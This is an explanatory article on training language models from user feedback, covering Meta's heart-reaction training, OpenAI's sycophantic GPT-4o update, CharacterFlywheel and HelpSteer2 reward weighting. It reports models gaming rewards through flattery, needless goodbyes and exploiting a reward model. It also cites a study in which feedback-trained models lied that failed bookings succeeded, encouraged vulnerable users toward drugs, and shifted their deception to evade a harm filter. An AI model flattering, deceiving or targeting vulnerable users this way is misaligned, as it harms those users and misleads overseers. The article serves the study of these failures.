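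More detailed labels can help too. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave a yes-or-no label to each function in a program as well as to the whole program. Training a small coding model on both kinds of label raised its score on a hard benchmark by 11.5% relative to ordinary KTO. The absolute gain was small, because the original model solved only about 5% of the tasks. The labels came from running tests on the code. When an AI model judged the functions instead, it marked too many as wrong, and the trained models got worse. Thumbs clicks are probably also less reliable than tests.

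### Reading a verdict from the next message

Many users who never click a thumb still react in their next message, by thanking the model, correcting it or repeating the request. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of each follow-up message to the coding assistant. It detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as received a click. Negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, so this method is also biased. The model's ratings matched those of human readers on 75% of a balanced sample.

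Estimates of how common such reactions are depend heavily on what counts as one. *WildFeedback* (2024) found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 WildChat conversations.

Some of this feedback shouldn't apply to everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a model trained on the complaint might give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used an AI model to sort negative feedback from real conversations. The model classified 47.9% of the cases as feedback that would apply to any user asking the same question.

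*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) called user feedback noisy as a training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that part of the problem is how researchers measure its benefit. They inserted errors into good answers, then asked models to improve them with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised a larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and a smaller one's from 43% to 78%. In cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that version 81% of the time for the smaller model but only 55% for the larger one.

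Complaints from real users also helped, raising the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%. That result is less certain, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated check of whether a real problem had been fixed. The study shows that a complaint helps a model repair one answer, but it didn't test whether training on complaints improves a policy.

### Learning from reactions every night

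In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its users' reactions for weeks. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp repeated this in 127 runs, some lasting a year.

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A daily exam scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched requests not used in its training. The model scored about 13 before training. The table shows the average score after 14 days in the first experiment.

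| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The self-judging models learned quickly and then got worse. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 a week later. Kongsilp ran the version with the user's words for a year, and it ended at 5, while a run trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

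Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate classifier that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. The first version averaged about 40 on day 14 with users who stated their verdicts plainly. More realistic users often thanked the model for trying before giving up, and the second version wrongly classified some of these thanks as approval. In three of its five runs, the model learned from such failures on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

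The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, not far below the 63 from training on true outcomes. Their scores then fell too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although failed attempts made up at most 10% of their training data. They had only about two attempts a day to learn from, compared with 20 for the runs with true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

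Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures. The first night gives better evidence, because the models all started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used the separate classifier, the model trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or below. The skill was also fragile. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, and the collapsed ones had mostly stopped buying.

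In the final experiment, a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed a booking or order correctly. They sincerely thanked the model in many conversations where it had failed. The third classifier identified their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad examples can't explain the whole decline. The difference between the two training methods was clearest on airline tasks, where all three runs trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and the three trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%.

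## What happened when models were trained on users' reactions?

Han and colleagues trained Meta's AI assistant to attract more heart reactions, using their click classifier as one of three rewards. Users gave it more hearts, but its helpfulness scores fell and it began saying goodbye for no reason.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for other first-day activity such as the number of prompts sent. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. For the same difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs, they were 7% lower.

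These associations are modest. If half of all users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. People who already like the assistant may click more hearts and come back more often, in which case earning more hearts wouldn't make anyone stay. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so no realistic training could raise that share by 10 percentage points.

### More hearts, less help

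The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward model based on labellers' comparisons, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted 0.3. The heart classifier's weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so some answers were scored for helpfulness and others for hearts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty.

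Meta then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The first two rows below come from that test, and the next two from offline tests on fixed prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
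| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in hearts runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Percentages are a poor guide here, because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. Using the sigmoid to convert the score gaps into preference rates gives a better idea of the size. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 means that labellers would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Helpfulness fell in both versions and safety violations rose by more than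 a percentage point, although Han and colleagues write in the introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

The goodbyes came from the training data. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

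Goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. If messages with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer reply may be an improvement for someone who wants company, but the A/B test did not measure whether users were better off.

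### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

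OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding another reward can reduce the primary reward's influence even if the primary reward itself doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while a thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher overall, 1.1 to 1.0, but at a weight of 1 the flattering answer does, 1.4 to 1.2.

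The evidence before launch was mixed. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

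The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's post also describes more serious effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

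It's unclear how much of this the thumbs reward caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked. In its post, OpenAI more cautiously gave an early assessment that each of the changes may have contributed. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The post doesn't describe a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Chief executive Sam Altman said the late March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't explain the whole problem.

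### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer post on May 2, it promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said OpenAI still paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly.

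OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI still learned from users' behaviour by continuously training GPT-5's router, the component that chooses which model answers each message, on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

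In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its safety evaluations. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer, less flattering model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold, according to Fortune (2026).

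### Click classifiers in Meta's social chatbots

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project kept clicks further from the final stage of training. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from labellers' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers' click classifiers had four biases that made them unsuitable as a direct reward.

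The classifiers had three familiar problems: they favoured long answers, compliments and goodbyes, and activities in which positive clicks are common. They had a fourth problem too, as their scores depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

Reinforcement learning would exploit the first two biases directly, because a policy can easily write longer answers or add a compliment and a goodbye. The policy has much less control over the other two, because Nie and colleagues trained it only on the last reply in a fixed conversation, so it couldn't change what the user had asked for or how the user had felt before. Those biases mainly make a score a less accurate measure of the reply itself.

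Nie and colleagues instead used two of the classifiers, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies, and the best-scoring one joined the training data if it passed a threshold. The policy then learned to imitate the selected replies. A reply with a needless goodbye could still be selected. The researchers also rebuilt the dataset for each version, so some selection pressure could build up from one version to the next.

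Removing a bias from the reward doesn't always remove it from the policy. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, so that adding them couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and began cleaning up the training prompts as well.

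### Version 12 and the comparison reward

The project's worst result came from the reward model trained on comparisons, not from clicks. Before each release, Nie and colleagues used conversations from ordinary users and internal ones from testers and contractors to calculate a predicted win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. A seven-day A/B test then measured engagement in terms of breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the chatbot, and depth, how much they used it if they used it at all.

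| Version | Predicted win rate, user traffic | Predicted win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest predicted win rate on user traffic, and it was the only version after the public launch to show a fall in depth. The fall was small, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, but it contrasts sharply with the gains of the versions before and after it. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had begun producing responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They set a limit of 65% on the predicted win rate, with 60% as the ideal.

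The paper's results give this 65% limit little support. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version after launch. However, any such rule is a guess because there was only one clear failure.

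Nie and colleagues also cite version 12 as a reason not to train directly on clicks, but it supports this only indirectly. Version 12 shows that a policy can exploit even a reward built from labellers' comparisons, and click data are noisier. It doesn't show how a click reward would have performed. Engagement is also a questionable measure, because a flattering chatbot might raise both breadth and depth.

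### Simulated users who reward harm

Several months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on thumbs feedback could teach a model to manipulate people (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which reacted to its replies. They used KTO to train the model on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

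They built four situations in which users might reward bad behaviour:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful desires, such as returning to drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
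- In political chats, users' questions revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters showed it too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward them, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

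Training can favour harmful replies to vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose 80% of ordinary users give sound advice a thumbs-up and 10% give one to harmful encouragement, while 10% of vulnerable users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns thumbs-ups from 78.6% of users, and giving everyone encouragement earns them from 11.6%. Giving ordinary users sound advice and vulnerable users encouragement earns 80.2%, so training favours this approach as long as the model can tell the groups apart. In an A/B test, the change would look like a modest improvement in satisfaction.

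Labellers are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general, but a user's messages may reveal a lot about that user.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed standard safety data into each round of training, which had little effect even at 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats the model's deception changed from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising that behaviour as harmful.

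Standard tests also missed much of the harm. The trained models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to change the behaviour in therapy chats, so it could have given a developer false confidence.

### Do real users reward harmful answers?

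One objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions, and so built in the feedback that rewarded harm. They concede that the advice chats were unrealistic, but reply that the 2% experiment requires only that a few real users reward bad answers and can be identified from what they write. They also cite a study by Wen and others (2024), in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right. A direct test would have meant deploying harmful models to vulnerable people.

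Later evidence from real users supports part of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs clicks on conversations with Claude and found that users tended to favour those with the potential to disempower them, which broadly means weakening their judgement or control over their lives. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a logged example of a user praising a chatbot for getting around its safety rules. The GPT-4o update shows that approval from ordinary users can coincide with worse behaviour on a very large scale.

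The Claude data show that the incentive exists, but not what a model would learn from it. The simulations make it plausible that a model would learn from users' clicks to single out vulnerable users. None of this evidence shows a deployed model doing so, and how often it would happen in practice is unknown.

### Comparing the remedies

A small weight on clicks limits the damage. Meta's moderate version gained about a third as many extra hearts as the aggressive one and lost a little over a quarter as much helpfulness. It didn't repeat its goodbyes, but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled. If the other rewards, such as a helpfulness reward model, score an honest reply and a convincing lie equally, any positive weight on thumbs, however small, will favour the lie. The GPT-4o update also suggests that a weight that is safe in one mix of rewards may not be safe after other parts of the mix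 change.

Han and colleagues suggest a hard constraint: counting the heart score only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Saying goodbye to someone who typed gibberish would then probably earn nothing. They didn't test this, and a fixed threshold would be stricter for some prompts than for others, because comparison scores aren't on the same scale across prompts. Requiring each answer to score at least as well as the original model's answer to the same prompt could avoid this problem. But either rule would still depend on how well the helpfulness score detects bad answers, and the booking chats show that a policy can learn bad behaviour that a filter misses.

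Selecting training examples, as Nie and colleagues did, is a milder method than reinforcement learning. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues found a similar difference at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). They trained policies to improve a weighted mix of 26 predicted user behaviours. When they used reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. Training with DPO on better and worse replies from the original model achieved similar gains in predicted retention with a fraction of the computing. But another method of training on such pairs made the policy repeat a filler word.

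There is only weak evidence that longer-term measures solve the problem of short-term flattery. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did better on both daily return and immediate preference. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a reply than a heart reaction is. Zhu and colleagues found the same in simulated conversations. Choosing replies for predicted return alone raised predicted retention less than half as much as using the full mix, because the predictions hardly differed between candidate replies.

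Retention also did not distinguish flattery from better support. Choosing replies only to make users agree achieved 95% of the full mix's gain in predicted retention. Users sent policies of this kind shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. In a live A/B test, a policy trained on the full mix increased both retention and signs of therapeutic progress. But the mix included several direct signs of constructive conversation, so the result doesn't show that retention alone would be a good target.

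A separate sycophancy test addresses the problem more directly. This was feasible before the GPT-4o update, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. The public benchmarks that Williams and colleagues tried would not be enough, because a model can behave well on general questions and badly with a few users it can recognise. A better test would use conversations like those the model has in practice and report results separately for people who seem vulnerable. Developers who also train on a sycophancy score, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, need a second measure that isn't used in training, because a model can learn to exploit the first. They also need to be willing to stop a release if the results are bad. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company relied on the A/B test and released the update.

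## How are ratings on several criteria combined into one score?

When people rate an output on separate criteria, the developer can decide how much correctness, clarity or brevity should count, whereas a click or a comparison leaves that decision to the person judging. But reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) documents how Nvidia did this, from the labellers' instructions to the final reward.

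### The five criteria

Labellers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had introduced the year before:

- Helpfulness: how well the answer gives the user what the prompt asked for. The instructions also call this an overall quality rating.
- Correctness: whether the answer is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt required.
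- Coherence: whether the answer is clear and consistent, without repetition.
- Complexity: how advanced the language is, from words a child would understand (0) to those of an expert (4).
- Verbosity: how long and detailed the answer is for what the prompt asked, from as short as possible (0) to very long (4).

In one example from the instructions, the prompt includes a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The same answer in a full sentence still gets 4 for correctness and coherence, but its helpfulness score drops to 3, while complexity rises to 1 and verbosity to 2.

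### Collecting and filtering the ratings

HelpSteer used one labeller per answer. HelpSteer2 used at least three, drawn from about 1,000 labellers in the United States hired through the data company Scale AI. Each labeller rated two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, to make the ratings more consistent. If the labellers' helpfulness ratings for an answer differed by more than 2 points, two more labellers rated it. Answers averaged 3.41 labellers each, which implies that about a fifth of them needed the extra two.

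The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed labellers who often disagreed with the others. They then dropped a prompt if the helpfulness ratings of either answer still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the data. Altogether, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the ratings, leaving 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

The table shows how agreement changed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This version squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

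| Criterion | Early ratings | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Some of the improvement is real, because the researchers clarified the instructions, for example on how to rate an answer to an unclear prompt. But discarding ratings that disagree also raises agreement automatically. In a later Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), several labellers compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and dropping the most disputed pairs raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, without any new judgements.

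Agreement on coherence stayed low partly because most answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same.

### Pooling several labellers' ratings

The simplest way to pool ratings is to take their mean. In slides on the dataset, Wang and colleagues object that one stray rating can distort it. If five labellers give 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the mean is 0.8, although four of them thought the answer was useless. The mean of the three ratings closest to each other is 0, as are the median (the middle rating) and the most common rating.

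The methods give different results when the labellers are more evenly split. The second and third rows below are invented examples.

| Five ratings | Mean of all five | Median | Most common | Mean of the closest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 and 4 tie | 3.7 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row could show the correctness ratings for the long answer about boiling water, if two labellers looked up the temperature on Everest and three didn't. Every method except the mean of all five ratings would then give full marks to a wrong answer. Dropping outliers helps when the outlying ratings are careless, but hurts when the minority has noticed something the majority missed. HelpSteer2's labellers also recorded how confident they were about correctness and ticked a box if an answer contained incorrect information. A developer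 could use these records to decide which ratings to keep.

Combining several people's comparisons raises a similar problem. For a small study using HelpSteer2 data, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) took the majority vote of three crowd workers, which always produces a winner when there are only two options. *HelpSteer2-Preference* averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. If two labellers slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, their scores would be −1, −1 and 1, with an average of −0.33, which rounds to 0. Pairs that rounded to 0 made up 22% of the data, and the researchers left them out of training. A majority vote would have kept the pair in this example and treated the first answer as the winner, but neither method keeps a record of the disagreement.

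### A reward model with five outputs

The HelpSteer2 reward model has the usual design, a language model with a small added layer, but the layer produces five numbers instead of one. Training makes these match the labellers' ratings by minimising the squared error:

loss = sum over the five criteria of (predicted rating − labellers' rating)²

Suppose the labellers rated an answer 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 on five criteria, and the reward model predicts 2.6, 3.5, 3.9, 2.1 and 2.4. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, so the loss, which is their sum, is 0.59. Correctness, the second criterion, has the largest error, so training corrects that prediction most strongly.

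Unlike a comparison loss, this loss has no arbitrary offset for each prompt, because the labellers' ratings fix the scale.

Squared error also affects how much a reward model learns about each criterion. A model that always predicted the average would have a mean squared error of 1.61 on helpfulness but only 0.42 on coherence, because coherence ratings vary less. Learning what makes an answer coherent can therefore reduce the error much less. When ratings are hard to predict, predictions close to the average also give a lower squared error, so predicted coherence probably varies even less than the labellers' ratings do.

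Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 gave the better answer a higher score 88.8% of the time. The same model trained on the original HelpSteer did so 66.1% of the time, even though that dataset had more rated answers. Using several labellers probably helped, but HelpSteer2 also contained answers from stronger and more varied models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better labelling.

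### The weighted quality score

For training the policy, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five predictions into what they call a goodness score:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The highest possible score is 7.6. Suppose one answer is rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, like the full-sentence answer about the song, and another is rated 4, 3 and 4:

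- First answer: 0.65 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.95
- Second answer: 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.80

With equal weights, the two answers would tie. The first answer wins here because a point of correctness adds 0.15 more to the combined score than a point of helpfulness.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 answers from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation. In the labellers' ratings, the mean is 5.87 and the standard deviation is about 2, so scores of 6.95 and 6.80 would become about 0.54 and 0.46. This changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.003, but not which answer wins or how much each criterion matters. Halving every reward affects the best policy in the same way as doubling the penalty.

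The penalty was still so weak that small gaps could matter. With a penalty weight of 0.003, a gap of 0.075 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the first answer over the second by e^25 (0.075 / 0.003 = 25), or about 70 billion. Training for 64 steps wouldn't move a policy nearly that far, but it would move it in that direction.

This training had modest results. On MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the policy's score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of the policy to keep, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high. Scores on two other tests of helpfulness barely changed, and a measure of truthfulness on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspect that the training prompts included too few questions of that kind. They also used the combined score to pick the best and worst of ten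 answers to each prompt for DPO, which avoided the fall in truthfulness but again brought only small gains.

### How Nvidia chose the weights

The researchers searched for the weights that best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench, rather than asking people how much they value correctness or coherence. The full search covered all five criteria and gave different results for their two reward models. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the documentation for the larger model, recommends the weights found for that model to anyone who wants a single score.

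| Criterion | 70-billion-parameter model | 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Both models learned from the same ratings, but one model's weight on helpfulness is less than half the other's. With the larger model's weights, the answer rated 3, 4 and 4 would beat the one rated 4, 3 and 4 by 0.44 instead of 0.15. Neither set of weights should be read as Nvidia's view of what makes a good answer.

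The exact weights also made little difference to benchmark accuracy. The search tried weights in steps of 0.01, but Wang and colleagues report that, for the larger model, steps of 0.1 lowered accuracy by only 0.1% and whole-number weights by 0.2%. Using the helpfulness prediction alone lowered it by 1.0%. Even these small benefits may be inflated, because the researchers chose the weights using the same questions they used to report accuracy.

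The weights may reflect weaknesses in RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that in its mathematics questions, the correct and incorrect answers format the final result differently, so a reward model can choose correctly without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 also decided which answer was better in some of the harder chat questions. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95%, and Nvidia's researchers no longer considered the benchmark useful for comparing them.

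### Stated and effective weights

A criterion can affect the ranking of answers only if its ratings differ between them. If every answer got 4 for coherence, a coherence weight of 0.45 would raise every score equally, and so would a weight of 45. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the criterion's ratings gives a better idea of its influence than the weight alone.

| Criterion | Weight | Share of total weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective share |
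|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 0.83 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 14% |

Coherence has 24% of the total weight but only about 14% of the effective weight.

Helpfulness and correctness ratings also overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.94. This is expected, since the helpfulness rating is meant to cover overall quality, including correctness. The score therefore comes close to counting one criterion twice, and the two ratings together carry about 86% of the effective weight. The overlap also explains why the two reward models could have such different helpfulness weights. Shifting weight between the two ratings changes few rankings, so the search has little basis for choosing one split over another.

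The pattern is similar in the original HelpSteer data. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, about 0.85). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raised this to only 73.0%.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for influence that takes these overlaps into account. It measures the correlation between one part of a reward and the total:

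correlation = (σ_i² + C_i) / (σ_i × σ)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the part (weight times spread, as in the table), C_i is the sum of its covariances with the other parts, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If coherence has the same correlation with correctness as with helpfulness, about 0.5, the formula gives correlations with the total of 0.97 for helpfulness, 0.98 for correctness and 0.61 for coherence. Most of the 0.61 arises because coherent answers tend to be correct and helpful too. Even with a weight of zero, coherence would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the total.

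These figures describe the HelpSteer2 answers as a whole. In reinforcement learning, a criterion's influence depends on how much the reward model's predictions for it vary among the policy's answers to the same prompt. A policy that always writes clearly gets almost no training signal from coherence. But if training started to garble its answers, a fall in coherence from 4 to 1 would lower the combined score by 1.35, more than a one-point fall in correctness would. A low effective weight can therefore be acceptable for a criterion that mainly guards against failures.

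### Putting the criteria on the same scale first

Nvidia standardised the total score, which doesn't change the effective weights. Standardising the scores on each criterion before adding them would make the effective weights match the stated ones, apart from the effect of overlap between criteria.

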